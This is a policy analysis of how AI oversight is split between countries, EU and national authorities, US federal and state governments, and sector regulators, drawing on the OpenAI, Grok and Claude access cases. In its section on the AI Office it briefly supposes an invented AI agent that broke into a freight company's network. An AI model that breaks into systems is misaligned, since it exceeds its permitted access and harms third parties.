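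The remedy is a deadline for the lead authority's draft decision. The ICCL (2023), an Irish civil liberties group, proposed nine months, with six more in exceptional cases. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), the lead authority will have 15 months and may get another 12, as McMahon explains in *New regulation to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints* describes a simpler procedure for cases without serious doubts about the facts or the law, in which the lead authority has 12 months from confirming that it is competent. The new rules apply only from 2 April 2027, according to MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* (2025). For an AI model, 27 months is a long time to wait for a draft decision, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

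### OpenAI in Italy and Ireland

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority and every national authority could act. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, the Garante suspended the ban and ordered several measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media.

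Other countries had opened investigations too. On 13 April, the Board set up a task force so that the national authorities could coordinate and exchange information (EDPB, 2024). The task force drew up a joint list of questions for OpenAI, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reported, but the authorities still made the decisions.

OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* noted that Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had also chosen Ireland. The Garante had opened formal proceedings only 20 days before the recognition. It sent Ireland the part of the case it thought concerned continuing infringements and kept the infringements it considered finished,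 such as OpenAI's failure to notify it of the breach. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the Board, which held that when a company acquires its first EU establishment during a case, the case passes to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion concerned continuing infringements. The court replied that the opinion "mainly" concerned them, so it could also cover others. As ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains, the court also objected that under the Garante's approach nobody could tell which authority was competent until the type of infringement had been decided.

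Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this unpersuasive. They argue that a lead authority gets its powers from the establishment, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If Italy has none either, no authority is responsible for overseeing what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. They add that about a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment, and that DeepSeek could defeat every pending case by opening one a month before the first fine. ADVANT Nctm instead expects Ireland to take up the allegations against OpenAI, so that the file "merely changes hands".

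Anyone can apply the court's rule by looking at two dates, but the company controls one of them, which is a serious defect in a rule for choosing a regulator. The gap Christakis and Monga describe is a real possibility but not yet established, because neither Italy's highest court nor the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the point. Other national authorities avoided the problem by sending their files to Ireland after February 2024.

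The case also shows that having a lead authority can affect how quickly regulators act. Italy imposed its ban in ten days, when there was no lead authority. Where there is one, other authorities can still take urgent provisional measures under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only on their own territory and for no more than three months.

### Parallel action over Grok's images

In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress real women and children in photographs. Governments acted separately, each using whatever law it had available.

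| Authority | Law | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French prosecutors | Criminal law | Began investigating after two lawmakers contacted them on 2 January; later raided X's Paris offices |
| Indonesia | Communications law | Blocked Grok on 10 January |
| Malaysia | Communications law | Blocked Grok on 11 January; later restored access |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Online Safety Act | Demanded an explanation by 9 January; opened an investigation on 12 January |
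| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Ordered X to keep documents; opened an investigation on 26 January |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Opened an inquiry on 17 February as lead authority |

The dates come from several reports, including Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images* for France, Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* for the two bans, and the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) for Ofcom. The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) gives the date of the Commission's investigation, and European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) gives the date of Ireland's.

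The countries that moved fastest used the bluntest measure, a ban. A country can impose one without establishing how a company assessed its risks, which Ofcom and the Commission had to investigate. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and can ask a court to block a site. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* quotes the law professor Lorna Woods as saying that Ofcom could seek such an order at once, but only in "rare circumstances".

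X first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still use them through another part of the site, according to Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*. On 14 January X announced stronger restrictions. According to The Express Tribune (2026), xAI limited image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where such content is illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines later restored access.

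The company changed its product twelve days after the French complaint, before the Commission or the Irish authority had opened an investigation. It is impossible to tell which government prompted the change. The bans came three and four days before it and Ofcom's investigation two days before, and X also faced a public outcry and a threat of action from the Commission.

Parallel action worked quickly here because the harm was obvious from the images and any country could verify it without help. But the block depended on the law in the user's country, so someone in a country without a law against such images could still digitally undress a woman in Britain.

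Responsibility was also divided within the EU. The European Commission oversaw X's duties as a platform, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversaw the personal data in the same images. The Irish regulator said it had been in contact with X since the first media reports, but it opened its formal inquiry more than three weeks after the European Commission opened its own.

### What a home state can do alone

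A developer's home country can halt access to a model without the consent of any host country. On 12 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive was an export control, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers.

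No host authority has comparable power. Italy could ban ChatGPT only in Italy, while the United States could remove a model from every country in one step. The measure also reached much further than its stated target, since American customers lost access too. Anthropic may have had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

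Host countries had no part in the decision. A hospital abroad that relied on one of these models would have lost it because of a judgement about American security, and its own health authority could have done nothing. The same tool would not protect people abroad from a model that the home state considers harmless to itself. It would also fail once they have copies of a model that anyone can download.

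Responsibility was unclear even inside the United States. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that two presidential directives earlier that month had assigned AI security tasks across the government without mentioning export controls. The Commerce Department still used export controls within weeks.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way for hosts to rely on home authorities without simply trusting them. An international organisation would set minimum standards for national oversight of civilian AI and check whether each country's authorities apply them. It would certify countries, and governments would oversee their own companies. Members would enforce the scheme by refusing imports whose production involved AI from uncertified countries. They could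 also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI developers need.

Civil aviation is the model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines but cannot ground aircraft. Its standards matter because countries with large markets act on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet the standards, and airlines from a country that fails may not add services to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights in the meantime, but the restriction on new routes gave Mexico a strong reason to improve its oversight.

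This would close the gap that BCCI used, since a developer registered in a country with a weak authority would lose its markets. Host countries would also not have to inspect every foreign developer themselves. But the pressure works in aviation because an aircraft has to land, and officials can then see it and tell whose it is. An importer often cannot tell whether a foreign supplier used a particular model to design a part or write software. Chips are easier to track, but cutting off the supply of chips does nothing about models that already exist.

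Large home states are a harder problem. The United States could downgrade Mexico with little harm to itself, but few countries could realistically refuse American AI if the United States failed certification. In aviation, regulators around the world trusted the FAA too much when they largely relied on its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first and European regulators followed, while the FAA waited until 13 March. Any certification scheme for AI should therefore leave hosts free to act on an emergency before the home authority agrees that there is one.

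The scheme also needs standards to certify against. Aviation authorities can base theirs on decades of accident reports, but testers of AI models still disagree about how to measure many dangers.

A network of government institutes works on that part of the problem. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how differences in method affect results. Later exercises covered AI agents. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more accurately.

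The network can make different countries' tests compatible, in Qian and colleagues' sense. That would be valuable to a certifying body later, and it requires no country to give up any power. The network cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and it cannot order a member to act on a test result.

This arrangement depends on members keeping institutes that can share their work. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 Horizon described the center's future as uncertain and relayed reports that some of its work might move to the National Security Agency. An intelligence agency may well have better testers for cyberattacks, but it would probably share fewer of its results with other members, such as Kenya.

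## Dividing between a central authority and its member states

Unlike separate countries, the members of a union or federation share a legislature, which can decide what the centre oversees and what it leaves to them. The economist Wallace Oates set out the standard argument for making that choice in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). People in different places often want different things from a public service, so a central government that supplies the same level everywhere will give some places too much and others too little. Oates argued that each place should choose its own level, provided that the service affects only the people who live there and the centre cannot supply it more cheaply.

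### When a common rule is better

Suppose two states each decide how strict to be with AI developers. A state that chooses strictness x gains θx and bears a burden of x²/2, while the other state gains sx. A state that considers only itself chooses x = θ, but the best choice for both states together is θ + s. Compared with that joint best, local control loses s²/2 from each state's choice, or s² in total. A central authority takes the effect on neighbours into account but, in Oates's argument, sets one rule for everybody. If the states' values of θ differ by D, the best common rule loses D²/4 in total, so it does better than local control when s is more than half of D.

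If θ is 8 in North and 4 in South, the common rule causes a loss of 4. Local control causes a loss of 1 if s is 1, but 9 if s is 3. With n states, the common rule is better when (n − 1)s exceeds the standard deviation of θ, so even small effects can matter in a large union. In a union of 27, an effect of 0.1 on each of the other members adds up to 2.6.

One state's strict rules can also harm its neighbours. If strict rules in North lead a developer to withhold a useful model from South as well, s is negative, and states left to themselves will be too strict instead of too lax. The losses depend only on the size of s, so a large harmful effect also favours a common rule.

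A central authority that could tailor its rules to each state would do at least as well as either arrangement. Oates assumed that it could not, which is reasonable if the authority knows less about local conditions than the states do.

General-purpose models meet neither of his conditions for local control. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so a flaw in it affects every state, and there are too few testers for each state to employ its own. But how a school uses AI to mark essays, or a police force uses it to search for faces, mostly affects local people, who may reasonably disagree with people in neighbouring states about it. This suggests that the central authority should oversee models and the member states should oversee uses. However, a chatbot is a use that consists almost entirely of a model, and legislators have to decide which category it belongs to.

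### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets common rules and largely prevents member states from adding restrictions of their own, so the division of responsibility concerns enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that division and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Four articles of the Act matter most to the division.

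Article 70 requires each member state to appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can order changes or impose penalties. A state that appoints several must choose one as its single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes this body as the central contact for the European Commission's AI Office and for the authorities of other member states. In Article 70, the Omnibus changed only the paragraph on guidance to companies.

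Article 74 gives some sectors their own authorities, and the Omnibus did not change this. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, explains that financial supervisors oversee AI in banks under Article 74(6), while Article 74(8) provides separately for policing, migration and justice. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions under Article 74(9).

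Article 88, which the Omnibus also did not change, gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 75, which now gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

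| What needs oversight | Who oversees it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | 88 |
| A system built by the model's own developer, or by another company in the same group | AI Office, with the four exceptions below | 75(1)(a) |
| Exception: systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices | National authorities | 75(1)(a)(i) |
| Exception: safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity | National authorities | 75(1)(a)(ii) |
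| Exception: systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions | National authorities, including financial supervisors | 75(1)(a)(iii), 74(6) |
| Exception: systems for the administration of justice | National authorities | 75(1)(a)(iv) |
| A system that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine | AI Office, without exceptions | 75(1)(b) |
| A system built on another company's model | National authorities, unless it is part of a very large platform | 70, 74 |
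| A deployer outside the provider's group | National authorities | 75(1) |
| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | 74(9) |

The Commission's November 2025 proposal excepted only regulated products, and legislators added the other three exceptions. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise the excepted systems.

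The exception for policing is narrow. It covers only systems that a police force itself provides, and only if the force or its group also developed the underlying model, which must be rare. If a police force buys a chatbot from the company that developed the model, the AI Office oversees the company and a national authority oversees the police. The exception also applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph is about finance, so it is hard to see what the wording means for police and border authorities. The exceptions for courts and infrastructure remove more from the AI Office's oversight, because they depend on what a system is for, regardless of who provides it.

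### Ownership as a boundary

In the invented case of the hospital's agent, suppose country C, where the hospital is, belongs to the EU. If the company in A built both the model and the agent, the AI Office oversees that company, and C's authority oversees the hospital. If another firm built the agent on A's model, the AI Office oversees only the model, and national authorities oversee the agent and the hospital. If the agent is part of a medical device, national authorities oversee it no matter who built it.

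Giving the AI Office oversight of both the model and the system makes sense because a fault in a chatbot often begins in the model. An office that oversees both can link the fault to the model without relying on another authority for information. Including companies in the same group also stops a developer from avoiding the AI Office by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary.

But the agent is equally dangerous whether or not A's company owns the firm that built it. By buying that firm, A's company could move the agent from national to central oversight. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary similarly changed which data protection authority took the lead. The effect is milder here because the same rules apply whichever authority is in charge, but a company can still influence who enforces them.

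A national authority that suspects a breach by a system overseen by the AI Office can ask the office to investigate. Within four months, the office must tell the authority that it intends to act or explain why it won't. The office must also notify a national authority before restricting a system in that authority's market. The office can inspect business premises, but where national law requires a warrant, it must apply to a national court. The court may check whether the inspection is excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

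A company can also limit how information is shared within the Commission. The Commission's AI Office oversees Grok on X because X is a very large platform. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent if the provider intended this or failed to take adequate precautions. The Commission already oversees X under the Digital Services Act. But according to the European Union's explanatory recitals to the Omnibus, it may use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which a company under investigation has little reason to do.

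Data protection authorities worried about losing authority to the AI Office. In Joint Opinion 1/2026, of 20 January, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for clearer limits on the office's remit, to exclude the EU institutions that the Supervisor oversees. They also wanted data protection authorities to keep their independence and powers when requesting information about an AI system from market surveillance authorities.

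The final text meets most of these objections. It lists the systems that the AI Office oversees and, in a recital, excludes those of EU institutions. A recital only guides interpretation, but Article 74(9) still gives the Supervisor its role in overseeing them. The amended Article 77 requires market surveillance authorities to hand over information "without undue delay" and preserves the independence of the bodies that request it. Those bodies can still ask a company directly if other laws allow it.

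### Appointing the national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and most were late. That September, Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had designated some 15 authorities and was one of seven countries with a single point of contact. By April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed eight such countries, three of them awaiting a final national decision. The list shows only contact points, so it may leave out countries that had appointed some of their authorities.

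Progress since then has been uneven. Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, became responsible on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August. The Dutch government published a draft law only in April. Mondaq's *Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act* describes the government's plan for eight authorities, two of them as coordinators, which would have to sign agreements on sharing information and interpreting the Act consistently.

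Legislators gave the late appointment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, national authorities mainly enforce the bans and the transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes.

Even if member states appointed all their authorities, those authorities would still have a lot to coordinate. CMS counts around 2,000 market surveillance authorities and 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, all of which might read the Act differently. The figure of 2,000 is probably too high, because it appears to include every product-safety authority in the EU, not just those appointed under the AI Act. The single points of contact keep the number of links between authorities manageable, and if authorities disagree about a national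 measure, the Commission can decide whether it was justified. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, finds that more than half of the national AI laws and bills since 2021 apply the Act. He concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission could not investigate or fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

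The Commission's first known step was modest. It sent requests for information on safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A Commission official had told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Campaigners had urged the office to use its powers early, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

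A shortage of staff may limit the office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Omnibus promises the office adequate resources but gives no number. It also lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems.

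Few people can complain to the office about a model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. The public can complain about AI systems, and the office can forward those complaints to national authorities. Only companies that build systems on someone else's model can lodge a complaint about the model. Insiders, such as a developer's engineers, can report anonymously. If the freight company in the invented case were in the EU, it could complain about the agent that broke into its network but would have no formal way to complain about the model behind it.

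A central enforcer should also be better able to withstand pressure from a developer's home country. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A small member state would find such a threat much harder to ignore. But with a central enforcer, a threat has to influence only one institution to affect enforcement everywhere in the EU.

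### American states make their own rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so states make rules as well as enforce them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

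New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The same developer will therefore deal with an emergency agency in one state and a financial regulator in another.

Other states concentrate on how people use AI. A Texas law requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with consumers, as WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports. The law also bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime, which shows how hard it is to regulate use without also regulating development.

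### Trying to displace state law without Congress

Congress can pre-empt (displace) state laws by passing a statute, but it has refused several times to do so for AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected a broad proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

President Trump then tried to act without a statute. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. But as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) explains, the executive branch cannot pre-empt state law by itself. It can sue, but a court must then find the state law invalid, for example because it unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states.

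The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May that the Commerce Department had still not completed its review of state laws, which was due within 90 days of the order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection authority, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied pre-emption means that a court finds that a state law must give way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never wrote that it must. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties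 group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. EPIC seems to be right that the statement alone could not pre-empt state law, because a policy statement doesn't bind courts, but it could still give companies an argument to use in court.

By then Colorado had replaced the law. Its 2024 act aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and xAI sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a version based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits cannot fully explain the change, since Colorado had postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump's order. Still, a state may decide that a law is not worth the cost of defending, so federal pressure can change state law even if the federal legal argument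 is weak.

### Ceilings and floors

A federal statute can pre-empt state law in two ways. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. A ceiling prevents states from going further, as federal law does for the fuel economy of cars. A ceiling produces one common rule, because the federal rule also applies in states that would have chosen a weaker one.

On 20 March 2026, the White House said in a framework for Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, as well as control over where to put data centres and over their own purchases of AI.

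Giving the centre oversight of AI development and the states oversight of many uses resembles the division that Oates's argument suggests. But that argument depends on the centre actually overseeing development. If Congress stopped states from doing so and put little in their place, it would leave a gap in oversight. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to an earlier attempt had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

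Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to answer that objection with a bill. Their first draft, in June, would have stopped states from regulating development for three years while binding the largest developers to federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these developers would publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee them and receive $300 million over three years.

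The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules for deployers, users and children. The restriction is narrow, but two of the three areas are central to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The midterm elections in November 2026 changed the bill's prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of the bill proposing "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can still veto them.

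### Does a strict state help or harm its neighbours?

The best argument for a ceiling is that developers usually release one model for the whole country. If one state requires changes to it, people in every other state get the changed model too, although they cannot vote for that state's legislature. State laws can also contradict each other. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of an industry association pointed to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they need to do so. He thought smaller companies would bear particularly heavy costs and that some services might leave the strictest states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

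In the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could try different rules for federal lawmakers to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. He also objected to the three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

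Fiefia's point about trying different rules is strongest for rules on how AI is used. If Utah limits how its schools use chatbots, other states can compare the results with their own. They learn less from a rule that makes a developer change its model everywhere, because no state still has the unchanged model for comparison.

The two sides disagree largely about whether s is positive or negative in the example of North and South. If strictness in one state protects the others, a floor is better than a ceiling. With s at 1, a federal minimum of 5 leaves North at its own choice of 8 and raises South from 4 to 5. The total loss is 0.5, compared with 1 under local control and 4 under the common rule. If s is −3, both states are too strict, and a floor cannot make them less strict. The loss is then 9 under local control and 4 under a common rule.

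Whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling for state rules probably depends on the duty. Once a developer has published a safety plan for California, anyone in Texas can read it, and preparing a similar one for New York should take little extra work. A strict publication rule in one state therefore mostly helps the others, which favours a floor. A rule on how developers may train a model could help or harm people in other states, depending on whether it prevents a serious danger or merely delays a useful product. The case for a ceiling is stronger for rules of this kind, provided the federal rule is a serious one. The FRONTIER Act as introduced put its ceiling on transparency and incident reporting, where the case for one is weaker.

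Under a federal floor, somebody also has to decide which state laws are stronger. Suppose federal law requires a private audit every six months, and a state requires a yearly test by its own officials. The state's law is stricter about who does the checking but less strict about how often it happens. If Congress names no authority to make the comparison, developers and attorneys general will have to argue over each state law in court.

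## Dividing by function: sectors of use and kinds of regulatory work

Whichever level of government has the power to oversee AI must decide which of its agencies does what. Most governments start with their existing agencies, which mostly cover sectors such as medicine or finance, but they can also give each agency one kind of work, such as testing.

If oversight is divided by sector, one regulator can follow a case from the first complaint to the fine, but a model used in ten sectors has ten regulators. If it is divided by kind of regulatory work, a testing agency can examine the whole model but has to refer each case to another body for any action against the developer. Britain has some of both, with sector regulators that have legal powers and a testing institute that has none.

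### Britain's regulators and their forum

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. According to the law firm Wiggin, the government expected existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. Ministers justified having no dedicated AI regulator by citing flexibility, agility and innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. There is also a practical reason to rely on existing regulators, since fairness in lending differs from fairness in choosing which patient a doctor sees first, and a financial regulator already knows about lending.

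Lord Harper, who served in the government that chose this approach, still defended it in a House of Lords debate in June 2026. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities for AI. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, the data protection regulator (ICO), the media regulator Ofcom, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in 2020. The medicines and vehicle regulators are not members. The forum has no legal powers, so each member still makes its own decisions.

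The forum's members worked together when Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain in 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that each of the four issued its own statement and that Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA could rely on ordinary consumer law because Meta both developed Muse and offered it to the public. Its task would have been harder if a hundred small companies had built agents on Meta's model.

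The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, does the testing. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI "is not a regulator". Developers cooperate voluntarily, so they can withhold a model from AISI before its release or go ahead with one that AISI thinks is unsafe.

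That access came into doubt in September 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan said that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that Britain had retained access to the most powerful models before release after weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. A medicines regulator does not have to negotiate for access to a product before release, because it can demand it by law.

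### One flaw in a clinic, a bank and a car

Suppose three companies have built products on a general-purpose model that occasionally drops the word "not" when it summarises a long text. In a clinic, software that summarises patients' records turns "do not give penicillin" into an instruction to give it. In a bank, a customer writes "I did not authorise this payment", and the complaints system records that she did. In a car, an assistant that reads out traffic notices directs the driver into a closed lane.

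| Place | British authority | What it can order | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Stop selling the software or recall it, if it counts as a medical device | The company that makes the software, and its distributors |
| Bank | FCA | Stop using the system, compensate customers, pay a fine | The bank |
| Car | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency | Recall the car to correct a safety defect | The car maker |

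Each order would protect people in one sector, but none would require the developer to correct the model, because the developer does not sell medical devices or cars and is not a bank. The regulators would have to rely on the companies they regulate to put pressure on the developer. A large car maker might succeed, but a small software company probably could not, and it might not know whether the fault was in the model or in its own code.

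In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) criticised this arrangement in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks.

Some regulators can act against a developer directly, but only for particular reasons. The ICO can act if the developer misuses personal data, and the CMA can act if it misleads consumers, but a misread traffic notice involves neither. Since 2023, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, and financial regulators can then give that supplier orders about its services to financial firms. If the Treasury designated the developer, those regulators might be able to have the flaw corrected for banks, but the clinic would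 benefit only if the developer chose to correct every copy.

Regulators therefore tend to focus on what their own firms can control. TLT (2026) describes an FCA review of firms' use of advanced models that can find weaknesses in software. The FCA concluded that the benefit depends on a firm's governance, controls and human oversight, not on which model it uses. This is sensible advice for a bank that cannot change the model, but it does not address a flaw in a model that both the bank and a clinic use.

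Division by sector also makes such a flaw harder to notice. Suppose each of the three regulators averages two reports of it a month and opens an inquiry if it receives five in one month. If the reports arrive independently, each regulator has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching five in any given month, and there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one of them will. An office that received all the reports would average six a month and reach five in about 71 per cent of months. It would also receive more reports of unrelated errors, so staff could recognise the pattern only if the reports named the model and described the fault well enough.

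### A new agency, a central office or duties on developers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new agency. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, argues that existing laws apply mainly when someone deploys a system, and that regulators cannot test or block a system before its release. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the agency would take complaints, test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order systems off the market and provide remedies in individual cases. It could deal with the missing "not" by acting against the developer itself.

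Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise the usual objection that a single regulator would know too little about each sector. The ICO told the committee that the challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be true, but the ICO is not in a position to judge whether current legislation is adequate for cars.

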